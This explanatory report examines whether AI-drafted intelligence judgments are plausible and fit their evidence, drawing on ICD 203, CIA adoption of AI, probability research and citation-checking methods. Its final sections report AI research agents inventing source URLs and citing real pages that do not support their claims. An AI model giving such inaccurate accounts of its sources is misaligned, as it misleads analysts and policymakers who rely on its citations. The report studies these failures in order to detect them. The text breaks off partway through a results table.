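# Whether AI-Generated Intelligence Judgments Are Plausible and Fit Their Evidence and Assumptions

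## Where does the requirement that an AI's judgment make sense come from?

An intelligence judgment is an analyst's conclusion, for example about what a foreign government intends or whether a suspect is spying, drawn from incomplete information and assumptions. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, can now write such judgments too, and analysts have to decide whether they are sound. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists what an AI tool would have to do to meet the rules that bind US intelligence analysts. McMahon, a US government analyst, wrote the report during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. One item on his list is that the tool's judgments must "make sense", by which he means that they must be plausible and fit the evidence and assumptions.

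In his hypothetical running example, a surveillance team follows a man suspected of espionage. The team reports that he drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. An analyst asks an AI tool what the team saw, and its summary is that the man drove "evasively".

The red lights, the one-way street and the stop are information, which is what the source reports before anyone interprets it. The claim that the man was trying to shake off watchers is a judgment. It rests on assumptions that the word "evasively" leaves unstated, including that the driver was the suspect, that he knew the streets, and that people who think they are being followed drive like this. The team could have made the same notes about a lost or drunk driver.

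### The directive behind the list

The distinction between information, assumption and judgment comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued for all the US intelligence agencies it oversees. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". It does not define information, and asks only that analysts distinguish statements that convey it from assumptions and judgments.

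Analysts need not write down every assumption, but they should state those that bridge an important gap in the information and those that are linchpins of the argument, without which the judgment would collapse or weaken badly. They should also explain how the judgment would change if an assumption turned out to be wrong. In McMahon's example, the identity of the driver is a linchpin. If a second surveillance report showed that somebody else was driving, the judgment about the suspect would collapse.

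ICD 203 grew out of an intelligence failure in 2002, when the agencies' National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment in the name of the whole intelligence community, got Iraq's weapons programmes wrong. McMahon recounts that Congress used the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 to require that somebody be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, free of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft, the working methods of the profession. ODNI issued the first ICD 203 in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015.

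The directive has five general standards, and the fifth is a list of nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty of their main judgments;
3. distinguish information from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show why the product matters to its reader and address implications;
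6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain whether and why a judgment differs from earlier ones;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

ODNI has the agencies grade their finished products against these standards, though whether two graders would reach the same mark is another matter.

For uncertainty the directive has a fixed vocabulary. An analyst who expresses likelihood in words must pick from one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities:

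| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Likelihood is how probable it is that something is true, in this case that the man was evading surveillance. Confidence is how strong the basis for that estimate is, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. Either can be high without the other. Someone who has examined a coin closely can put heads at even odds with high confidence. An analyst with one team's notes from one evening might call evasion "likely" but have low confidence in that estimate. ODNI forbids analysts from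 putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

Whether a judgment fits its evidence could depend on how much certainty it expresses. The same three observations may be enough to support "the man was probably evading surveillance" but far too weak to support "the man was almost certainly evading surveillance."

### What McMahon asks of an AI tool

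McMahon worked through the third and fourth of the nine tradecraft standards. He chose them because they are suited to basic testing with a simple AI tool and a sample set of documents.

Under standard 3, he starts with requirements for information. The tool must cite its source documents so that an analyst can open them and recreate the finding. It must mark what it takes directly from a document, for instance with quotation marks. It must also be able to report facts without characterising them unless the analyst asks for a characterisation, and the word "evasively" fails this requirement.

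The tool may characterise the driver's behaviour if it shows its grounds for doing so. For example, it could list what the driver did and add that such behaviour may indicate counter-surveillance, citing a source that describes what counter-surveillance looks like. The analyst can read that source and decide whether it is reliable and whether it applies to this case. McMahon also wants the assumptions to stay consistent throughout a project but change when new information undermines them. His test case is the second surveillance report, in which the car has a different driver.

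He suggests a prompt for the judgment itself that asks what the subject's activity means for an espionage investigation and tells the tool to keep information, assumptions and judgment separate. The tool must follow that format every time and should identify the linchpin assumptions. He then requires that the result make sense.

Standard 4 concerns alternative explanations, such as the lost driver. Each must meet all the criteria for standard 3. McMahon repeats that an alternative must make sense, though here he mentions only plausibility, not fit. The tool must also explain why the alternative is less persuasive than the main judgment, and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. Presumably an alternative may fit somewhat worse than the main judgment and still deserve its place, but McMahon doesn't say how much worse.

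He also doesn't define "plausible" or "fit" for the main judgment. Most of the other requirements can be checked by opening the cited document, finding the passage and comparing the words, but there is no obvious procedure for checking whether a judgment makes sense. He doesn't say who should find it plausible, or with what background knowledge. Nor does he say whether a judgment fits the evidence when nothing in the evidence contradicts it, or only when the evidence favours it over rival explanations. Evasion passes the weaker test because no observation in the surveillance report rules it out, but getting lost and being drunk pass it too.

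McMahon's notes mention a recommended experiment, for which he kept the standards simple and testable, but he reports no trial results from which a reader could infer what he had in mind. He also gives no data to support his expectation that AI tools "may well be able to meet these standards."

The closest wording in the directive is in standard 6, where ODNI asks that relevant information and "coherent reasoning" support every judgment, that products be internally consistent, and that they acknowledge significant information on both sides. This covers much of what "fit" should require, including attention to contrary evidence, which McMahon's short phrase leaves out. It does not settle how strong the support must be. "Plausible" appears in standard 4, as a description of the alternatives worth assessing, but it isn't defined there either. ODNI covers accuracy separately, in standard 8, so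 it treats arguing well as different from being right, and an analyst can argue well and still be wrong.

### How a language model drafts an assessment

AI tools that answer from a library of documents commonly use retrieval. Software cuts the documents into passages and represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same with the analyst's question, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and places them in the LLM's input with the instructions. The LLM then writes the assessment one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next piece given all the text so far, then selects one.

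The drafts read well because training has made fluent, professional-sounding continuations probable. But the basic procedure does not compare a finished sentence with the passages that are supposed to support it. If the search misses an important passage, such as the second surveillance report, the model may fill the gap with what documents of this type usually contain. The model generates citations the same way it generates prose, so it can cite a real document for a claim the document does not support. In an espionage file, "evasively" is a very probable word after red lights and a one-way street, whether or not anyone has established evasion. Developers can add a separate checking step, and newer models write out intermediate reasoning in which they catch some of their own mistakes, though the same generator produces that reasoning too. McMahon warns that the output of tools such as ChatGPT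 can look convincing while containing errors or being "entirely fraudulent".

He worries about the reader as much as the tool. He cites studies of office workers in which some people did better work with AI, but many let the tool's judgment replace their own. An analyst who does that has stopped checking whether the judgment makes sense.

### Why the question is now a practical one

When McMahon wrote in June 2024, AI-drafted judgments were mostly a prospect. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he also announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms. He said they will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but "won't do the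 thinking for our analysts". He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Accounts differ on how independently AI produced the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved in writing it, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it. None of the three gives the report's subject or describes how anyone checked it, so the report is evidence that the CIA has begun generating intelligence reports with AI, but not of their quality.

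The CIA does not intend to wait for certainty before adopting AI. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a "risk-free approach" to emerging technology does not exist. *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which policymakers hand over their sensing of the world and their sense-making to people with the time and access to do both. On that description, an analyst who has an AI tool draft the key judgment delegates part of the sense-making a second time.

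### Official guidance on AI in analysis

McMahon proposed that ODNI amend ICD 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ODNI does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The published directive has no passage on AI, and ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no AI revision to ICD 203. The list carries a notice that all policies are under review. ODNI no longer updates the page, so a newer version of the directive could exist without appearing there.

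Other documents do address AI. In December 2024, according to Federal News Network, ODNI standardised how analysts cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. A month later, it issued a directive on AI, ICD 505. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge or reject a tool's recommendations. Recipients must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they get, unless secrecy or security prevents it. On analytic quality, the directive mostly refers back to ICD 203, requiring agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow the existing standards. Analysts must therefore still look to standard 6 for the meaning of "make sense".

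Even that arrangement is in some doubt. ODNI built ICD 505 on a Biden-era memorandum, National Security Memorandum-25, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. It is unclear whether that phrase covers ICD 505, since the new memorandum names neither ICD 505 nor ICD 203. It orders agency heads to bring their policies into line and review them every year. It also gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, to be published only "where appropriate". Those methods could in principle cover written judgments, but the memorandum's own definitions are about systems. For instance, it defines reliability as a system performing as required without failure, but does not specify what that would mean for a tool that writes assessments.

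Outside the federal agencies, the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA) published the third edition of its *Intelligence Analysis Standards* in May 2026, with contributors from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. It reproduces the nine US tradecraft standards and accepts AI as a legitimate tool, but requires human oversight, a record of the model's limitations, and attention to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. AI-assisted work must also be reproducible and open to audit, with a record of where the data came from. These requirements overlap with the first items on McMahon's list, which concern citing and recreating a finding. An analyst could satisfy them all with a complete, repeatable record of how a tool got from three traffic violations to "evasively", but IALEIA gives no test for whether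 that step was reasonable.

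## What do plausibility and fit require?

McMahon's demand that a judgment make sense contains three requirements, and a judgment can meet any two of them and fail the third.

A judgment is plausible if it is believable given what is already known about the world. It fits the evidence if any contradiction with accepted evidence is explained and the evidence supports the judgment as strongly as its wording implies. It fits the assumptions if it follows without unstated assumptions and the stated ones don't contradict one another or the evidence. The requirement that assumptions not contradict one another comes from McMahon.

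Suppose an AI tool reads the surveillance notes and concludes that the suspect was signalling to an accomplice, on the stated assumption that his service uses traffic violations as a code. Given that assumption, the driving is what one would expect, and nothing in the notes contradicts the conclusion. The conclusion fits the evidence and the assumption, but it isn't plausible, because a spy would want to avoid police attention and signalling by running red lights would attract it.

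If the tool concludes instead that the man handed documents to his handler (the intelligence officer who directs a spy), the judgment is plausible and its assumptions may be consistent. But it doesn't fit the evidence if the team kept the car in view the whole time and saw nobody approach it.

Inconsistent assumptions can be harder to spot. Suppose the tool concludes only that there is some chance the suspect was evading surveillance, which is plausible and modest enough for the evidence. But the draft first treats his quiet afternoon as his normal routine, which assumes he never noticed the team that day, and then treats the red lights as evasion, which assumes he had. A reader who compared only the conclusion with the notes would miss the contradiction.

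Plausible is also a weaker word than probable. It is plausible that the man was evading surveillance, that he was lost, and that he was drunk, but if these explanations exclude one another, at most one can have a probability above 50%. ODNI also treats improbable alternatives as plausible when it tells analysts that plausible alternatives matter particularly where a low-probability event could have a large impact.

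Truth is distinct from both plausibility and probability. If the man was rushing to a hospital, the evasion judgment is false, but it was no less plausible, and it was no less probable on the available evidence until somebody learned about the hospital.

### Why a better story can be less probable

Adding detail to an account often makes it more believable, and it can never make it more probable. For any two claims A and B,

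P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both are true is also a case in which A is true. This is the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow it, and found that most did not when the added detail improved the story.

Their best-known problem describes Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Among undergraduates without statistical training, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. Among doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, 85% did the same.

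Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule out the possibility that participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their ranking broke no rule. When the shorter statement said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Training helped only once the comparison was obvious. When graduate students with several statistics courses rated the two statements directly, 36% made the error.

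People who knew the subject made this error too. The researchers gave 103 physicians short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% ranked a typical symptom together with an unusual one (shortness of breath with partial paralysis) above the unusual symptom alone. Of 62 physicians asked afterwards, 60 said they had read each item as leaving room for other symptoms, so a misreading does not explain the result.

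Two of the experiments come close to intelligence work. In one, 171 students read about Mr P., a mild, rather secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked the police's possible conclusions by probability. One conclusion was that he had killed an employee, and half the students saw a version that added a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. The version with the motive got a better average rank (2.90 against 3.17, where 1 is the most probable). Half of the students who saw that version ranked it above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, while 23% of the others ranked the killing alone above it.

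In the other, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, estimated probabilities for the following year. One group's average estimate (a geometric mean) for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was 0.14%. A separate group's average for both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

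Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. An analyst who opens an AI's draft is in the same position, because the draft gives one detailed version of events without a plainer one to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman thought separate groups were the more realistic test of everyday reasoning because people usually lack that comparison.

They built their problems to produce errors, so the percentages do not show how often people make them in ordinary work. "Probable" may also mean something like "believable" to many people, who then answer a slightly different question from the one asked. This can't be the whole explanation, because one experiment never used the word. Students bet on sequences of die rolls, and 65% of those playing for real money chose a longer sequence over a shorter one that it contained. Even so, a reader who takes "probable" to mean "believable"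 will make the same mistake with an intelligence assessment. The participants were all people, so the results bear on an AI tool's readers and not directly on the tool.

In the surveillance case, "he was evading surveillance on his way to meet his handler" is a better story than "he was evading surveillance" because it supplies a motive and connects the driving to the espionage investigation. But it cannot be more probable, because he might have been evading surveillance for some other reason, such as an affair or a visit to a drug dealer. Tversky and Kahneman similarly observe that a lawyer who fills in a missing motive strengthens the case by making it more coherent, although the added detail can only lower its probability.

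Detail is still useful. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more informative than one of between 3% and 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to prove right. A policymaker may well want to hear about the handler. The tool should then state the likelihood of the meeting and the evidence for it separately, so that the reader does not assume the evidence for evasion also supports the meeting.

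Rewording a question can reduce this error. In a survey problem about heart attacks, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the researchers asked how many out of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when they also asked first how many of the men were over 55. An analyst could similarly ask in how many of 100 drives like this one the driver was evading surveillance, and in how many he was both evading surveillance and going to meet a handler. This may not work as well in an espionage file, since the researchers found the error in the Linda problem much harder to reduce than the one in the survey.

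### How strongly the evidence must support the judgment

"Fits the evidence" can mean at least three things. The evidence may be consistent with the judgment, so that it does not contradict it. It may support the judgment by making it more probable than it was before. Or it may be sufficient for the wording, making the judgment as probable as its wording indicates. A draft can be consistent with every document in the library without being supported by any of them, or have real support that is still far too weak to justify the word "likely".

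Bayes' rule shows how far apart these are. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule gives the probability of H once the evidence is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The same formula holds for "not H", with the same P(E) at the bottom. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the rule in terms of odds:

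P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds of a hypothesis after considering the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The evidence supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, makes no difference if it is 1, and counts against the hypothesis if it is below 1.

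Suppose that in the surveillance case, before reading the notes, the analyst puts the probability that the man was evading surveillance on this drive at 10%. This is the prior probability. Suppose also that the kind of driving described in the notes occurs in 60% of drives in which somebody is evading surveillance and in 20% of other drives. The likelihood ratio is then 60/20, or 3. The prior odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

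Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such drives, 100 involve evasion, and 60 of those show the driving pattern. Of the 900 that don't involve evasion, 180 also show it. The pattern therefore appears in 240 drives, and 60 of those, or a quarter, involve evasion.

The notes are evidence of evasion, since they raise its probability from 10% to 25%. But on ODNI's scale that only moves the judgment from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", so a tool that wrote "the suspect was likely evading surveillance" would have got the judgment wrong. The error would be easy to overlook because everything the tool said about the evidence could be correct.

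With the same 10% prior, other invented figures for the driving give quite different results:

| Driving seen when evading | Driving seen otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Probability of evasion afterwards | How well "likely" fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 5% | Consistent, but the evidence counts against evasion |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% | Consistent, with no support |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% | Supported, but too weakly |
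| 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | Supported strongly enough |

The evidence doesn't contradict evasion in any of the four rows, so a test of consistency alone would pass them all. Starting from this prior, it takes a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach 55%, where "likely" begins, and 171 to reach 95%, where "almost certain" begins.

The choice of word also depends on the prior. An analyst who began at 30%, perhaps because the man had shaken off a team before, would reach 56% with the same likelihood ratio of 3 and could properly write "likely". The two analysts would choose different words even though they give the driving the same weight. To judge whether "likely" fits the evidence, a reader therefore needs to know how probable the judgment was beforehand as well as what evidence the draft contains. That prior probability depends on background knowledge, which is how plausibility enters the calculation.

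The handler story shows how easily support and probability are confused. Suppose that 30 of the 100 evasive drives are on the way to a handler and that the driving appears in 80% of those, because a spy heading for a meeting takes more trouble to lose watchers. That makes 24 of the 240 drives in which the driving appears, or 10%. The driving is more probable on the handler story than on evasion in general (80% against 60%), and the likelihood ratio is also higher, at about 3.6. Anyone who picked the account that made the notes least surprising would pick the handler story. But it is less than half as probable as evasion in general, because its probability before the notes was 3%, against 10% for evasion.

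Real analysts rarely have such figures. The 20% is especially hard to estimate, because "other drives" includes drivers who are lost, drunk or late, and each group drives differently. One way to separate them is to compare several hypotheses in a matrix. The calculation also treats the three violations as one observation. A driver who runs a red light is probably more likely to go the wrong way down a street, whatever his reason, so giving each violation its own ratio of 3 and multiplying them would count much of the same evidence three times. The figures also assume that the suspect was driving, though an analyst could give that assumption a probability too.

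Still, rough numbers are often enough to catch an overstatement. An analyst who starts from a prior near 10% can defend "likely" only by believing that evasive drivers are about eleven times as likely as others to drive this way. Many people who would accept the word "likely" would hesitate to accept that ratio.

### Whether a good explanation deserves extra credit

People often reason by asking which account best explains what they have seen, and seldom by using likelihood ratios. Many philosophers endorse this kind of reasoning, which they call inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of somebody who finds breadcrumbs, butter, jam and an empty milk carton in the kitchen one morning and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A hungry burglar could have left the same mess, but that explanation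 is more contrived.

Defenders of this kind of inference judge explanations by their theoretical virtues. *The Art of Abduction*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Igor Douven, lists simplicity, scope, internal coherence and coherence with background knowledge among them. Evasion does well by these standards because it explains the red lights, the one-way street and the stop with a single motive, and it coheres with the man being under investigation for espionage. Getting lost explains the one-way street and the stop, but it explains the red lights less well.

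Scientists have made impressive discoveries by looking for the best explanation of their evidence. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed that an unseen planet would explain the difference better than a fault in the theory would, and observers later found Neptune. An analyst with three sentences of surveillance notes has far fewer ways to check an explanation than the astronomers had.

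The simplest version of the rule is to believe the best available explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that this may be "the best of a bad lot", because the true explanation might be one that nobody has thought of. The objection applies directly to an AI tool that compares its main judgment only with alternatives it produced itself. The tool could judge evasion a better explanation than being lost or drunk when the man was in fact driving to a hospital. Adding "none of the above" makes the list complete but helps little, because that option predicts nothing in particular and so explains nothing.

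Defenders have answered by weakening the rule. One proposal is to accept the best explanation only if it is good enough, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough". Another, from the philosopher Theo Kuipers, allows us to conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. His version avoids van Fraassen's objection, but it no longer justifies an analyst in calling evasion "likely", because that word describes how probable evasion is, not how it ranks against other explanations.

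Another objection, from Bayesians, is that evidence bears on a hypothesis only through probabilities, and that simplicity, scope and coherence matter only so far as they track those probabilities. Van Fraassen argued that a better explanation must say more, and that a claim that says more cannot be more likely to be true. His argument certainly holds for the handler story, which contains the evasion claim and adds to it. It doesn't apply to the choice between evasion and drunkenness, because neither contains the other, so the better explanation may also be the more probable one.

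Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, give the objection a more exact form. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. They hold that

P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

so that once the observation is in, learning that the hypothesis would explain it adds nothing. In their example, researchers know from a large group of patients what share of people with lung cancer after the age of 50 had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before it. That share is a good estimate of the probability that a particular patient was a heavy smoker. Being told that smoking would explain the patient's cancer gives nobody a reason to change the estimate. Likewise, if records showed that a quarter of people who drove like the suspect were evading surveillance, an analyst should say 25%, and should not go higher because evasion makes sense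 of the driving.

Climenhaga, in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, disputes this argument, saying that the equality fails even in cases with frequency data because the observation raises the probability of the hypothesis only given an explanatory connection between the two. This view is appealing in the surveillance case, where running red lights is evidence of evasion because evading somebody is a reason to run them. If the analyst learned that there was no such connection, the driving would no longer be evidence of evasion. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, also contends that Roche and Sober have not shown that there is nothing special about being explanatory, so the dispute is still open.

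A Bayesian can accept much of this. The figures of 60% and 20% already reflect the connection between evasion and red lights, so an analyst who raised the result above 25% because evasion "explains" the driving would be counting that connection twice.

The defenders' strongest point, at least for intelligence work, is that there are usually no records to consult, such as a file of 1,000 comparable drives. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that explanatory considerations should help people settle on the prior and on the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. An analyst who asks how well being lost would explain running red lights is in effect estimating how often lost drivers run them. Without such questions, the analyst would have no figures to put into Bayes' rule.

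Roche and Sober reject part of this too. They argue that nobody knows, before making any observations, how much a hypothesis will explain, so its explanatory power cannot justify a high prior. This objection is weaker when the analyst starts with a lot of information about the suspect, and analysts can still use explanation as a prompt for estimating how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. According to *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*, however, some commonly listed virtues are "informational virtues", which do not make a hypothesis more probable. Scope may be one of these, since an account that covers more can be wrong in more ways.

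The psychological findings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are mixed. When people can think of an explanation for a possible event, they tend to overestimate how likely the event is, and in some situations they greatly overrate simple explanations relative to complicated ones. But Douven found that participants who gave more weight to explanation when revising their probabilities tended to be more accurate. He and others have also found that rules that give good explanations extra probability can, on average, assign a high probability to the true hypothesis sooner than Bayes' rule does. However, someone who follows such a rule may accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Defenders reply that reaching the truth sooner may outweigh this drawback.

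Before an AI tool writes that evasion is "likely," it needs evidence that the observed driving is much more common among evasive drivers than among others, or that evasion was fairly probable to begin with. It is not enough that evasion is the best explanation on the tool's list. A reviewer may also count the draft's coherence as evidence, but its likelihood ratio exceeds 1 only if true judgments are coherent more often than false ones, which has to be measured. If a tool writes equally coherent accounts of evasion whether or not the driver was evading anyone, their coherence is not evidence of evasion.

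## Do the sources say what the AI says they say?

The likelihood ratios for the surveillance case assumed that the team reported red lights, a one-way street and a stop. If an analyst has read only an AI tool's summary of the report, somebody has to check this before weighing those observations, because the team may not have made them.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

Suppose an AI tool writes this short assessment from a file that contains a surveillance report, a vehicle register and a log of roadworks:

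> The suspect drove evasively, running two red lights and going the wrong way down a one-way street (surveillance report). The car belongs to him (vehicle register). There were no roadworks on the route (roadworks log). Trained intelligence officers often break traffic rules to expose people following them. The suspect was probably trying to lose the surveillance team.

The checker first splits the draft into claims that can each be true or false independently. The opening sentence contains four: the driver ran two red lights, he went the wrong way down a one-way street, he was the suspect, and he was driving evasively. The checker then marks each claim as information, an assumption or a judgment. For each informational claim, they open the cited document, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.

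| Claim | Kind | What the cited document contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver ran two red lights | Information | Two red lights | Supports |
| He went the wrong way down a one-way street | Information | The same manoeuvre | Supports |
| The driver was the suspect | Assumption | No identification of the driver | The tool should state it as an assumption |
| The driving was evasive | Judgment | The manoeuvres, with no reason for them | The tool should argue for it |
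| The car belongs to the suspect | Information | The suspect's name as owner | Supports |
| There were no roadworks on the route | Information | No roadworks as of 6 pm; the drive began at 8 pm | Does not address |
| Trained officers often break traffic rules | Information | No citation | No source |
| He was probably trying to lose the team | Judgment | No citation | The tool should argue for it |

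The roadworks claim may be true, but the log entry is two hours too old to show it. If the log had listed a street closure at 8 pm, the entry would have contradicted the claim, and the tool would have had to drop it. The analyst needs a later entry to check the claim, which matters because roadworks could explain why an innocent driver went the wrong way down a street.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used a convenient test of support from earlier research. They put "According to the cited pages" in front of the statement and asked whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. "According to the roadworks log, there were no roadworks on the route" fails this test because the log has no entry for the time of the drive.

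"Evasively" is a judgment rather than information from the file, because the team did not record why the man drove as he did. Even if the team had written that he seemed to be evading them, the tool could report only that the team thought so. Saying that he was evading them would still be a judgment.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers usually summarise checks of this kind with two numbers:

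Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / claims that need a source

Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

The draft makes five informational claims, and its citations support three of them, so its recall is 60%. It has four citations for the five claims, counting the surveillance report once for each manoeuvre. Three of the four citations support their claim, so its precision is 75%.

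A tool can improve one score without helping the reader much. If it deleted the citation to the roadworks log but kept the claim, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. Citing every document in the file after every claim would not lower recall, but it would sharply reduce precision.

The results also depend on what is counted. Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences, because there is no agreed definition of a single claim, and they required a source for every statement about the outside world. By that method, only one of the draft's five sentences passes, the one about the car's owner, so recall is 20%. The opening sentence fails because of the word "evasively", even though both of its manoeuvres are in the surveillance report. Precision falls to 33%. Because the same draft can score differently under different methods, percentages from studies that count differently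 are not comparable.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of research tasks that several later studies reuse, has a measure of precision called citation accuracy. An AI model extracts each statement with its source, merges duplicates and marks each pair "support" or "not support". A source that contradicts a statement therefore gets the same mark as one that doesn't mention it, although an analyst would want to know about the contradiction much more urgently.

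Neither number measures whether the tool's claims are true. If the surveillance team misread a street sign, its report can fully support a false claim. A passage can also support the tool's answer without having influenced it.

### Sources that do not exist

The most basic failure is citing a source that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often AI systems do this with web addresses. It counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited.

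Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Together they invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, against 4.8% for the eight models that did a simpler search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect how it works.

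They describe their figures as conservative, but a real page that went offline before the archive copied it would also count as invented, so some of the errors make the figures too high. Most of the systems date from 2024 and 2025.

This failure is also the easiest to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool helped less with a small model, GPT-5 nano, which ran the test but kept proposing addresses that had already failed. In an intelligence file with numbered documents, software could check that each cited document exists by looking up its number.

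### Real sources that do not support the claim

An AI tool can cite a real document for a claim the document does not contain, so checking that the source exists is not enough. This was already common in early 2023, when Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and had 34 people assess the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. On open-ended essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, which are closer to an analyst's questions than simple look-ups are, the figures were 44.3% and 67.8%.

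The assessors still found the answers helpful, rating them 4.5 out of 5 on average. YouChat had the highest helpfulness rating and the lowest precision and recall of the four. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest helpfulness rating, apparently because it often copied sentences from pages that did not answer the question. This comparison gives analysts little reason to assume that a helpful-looking answer is well sourced, though four products are too few to establish a general rule.

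Those products are now history, and more recent systems have much the same weakness. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models act as research agents on 130 questions. Their software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. It tested whether the link worked, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Results for six of the models were as follows:

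| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
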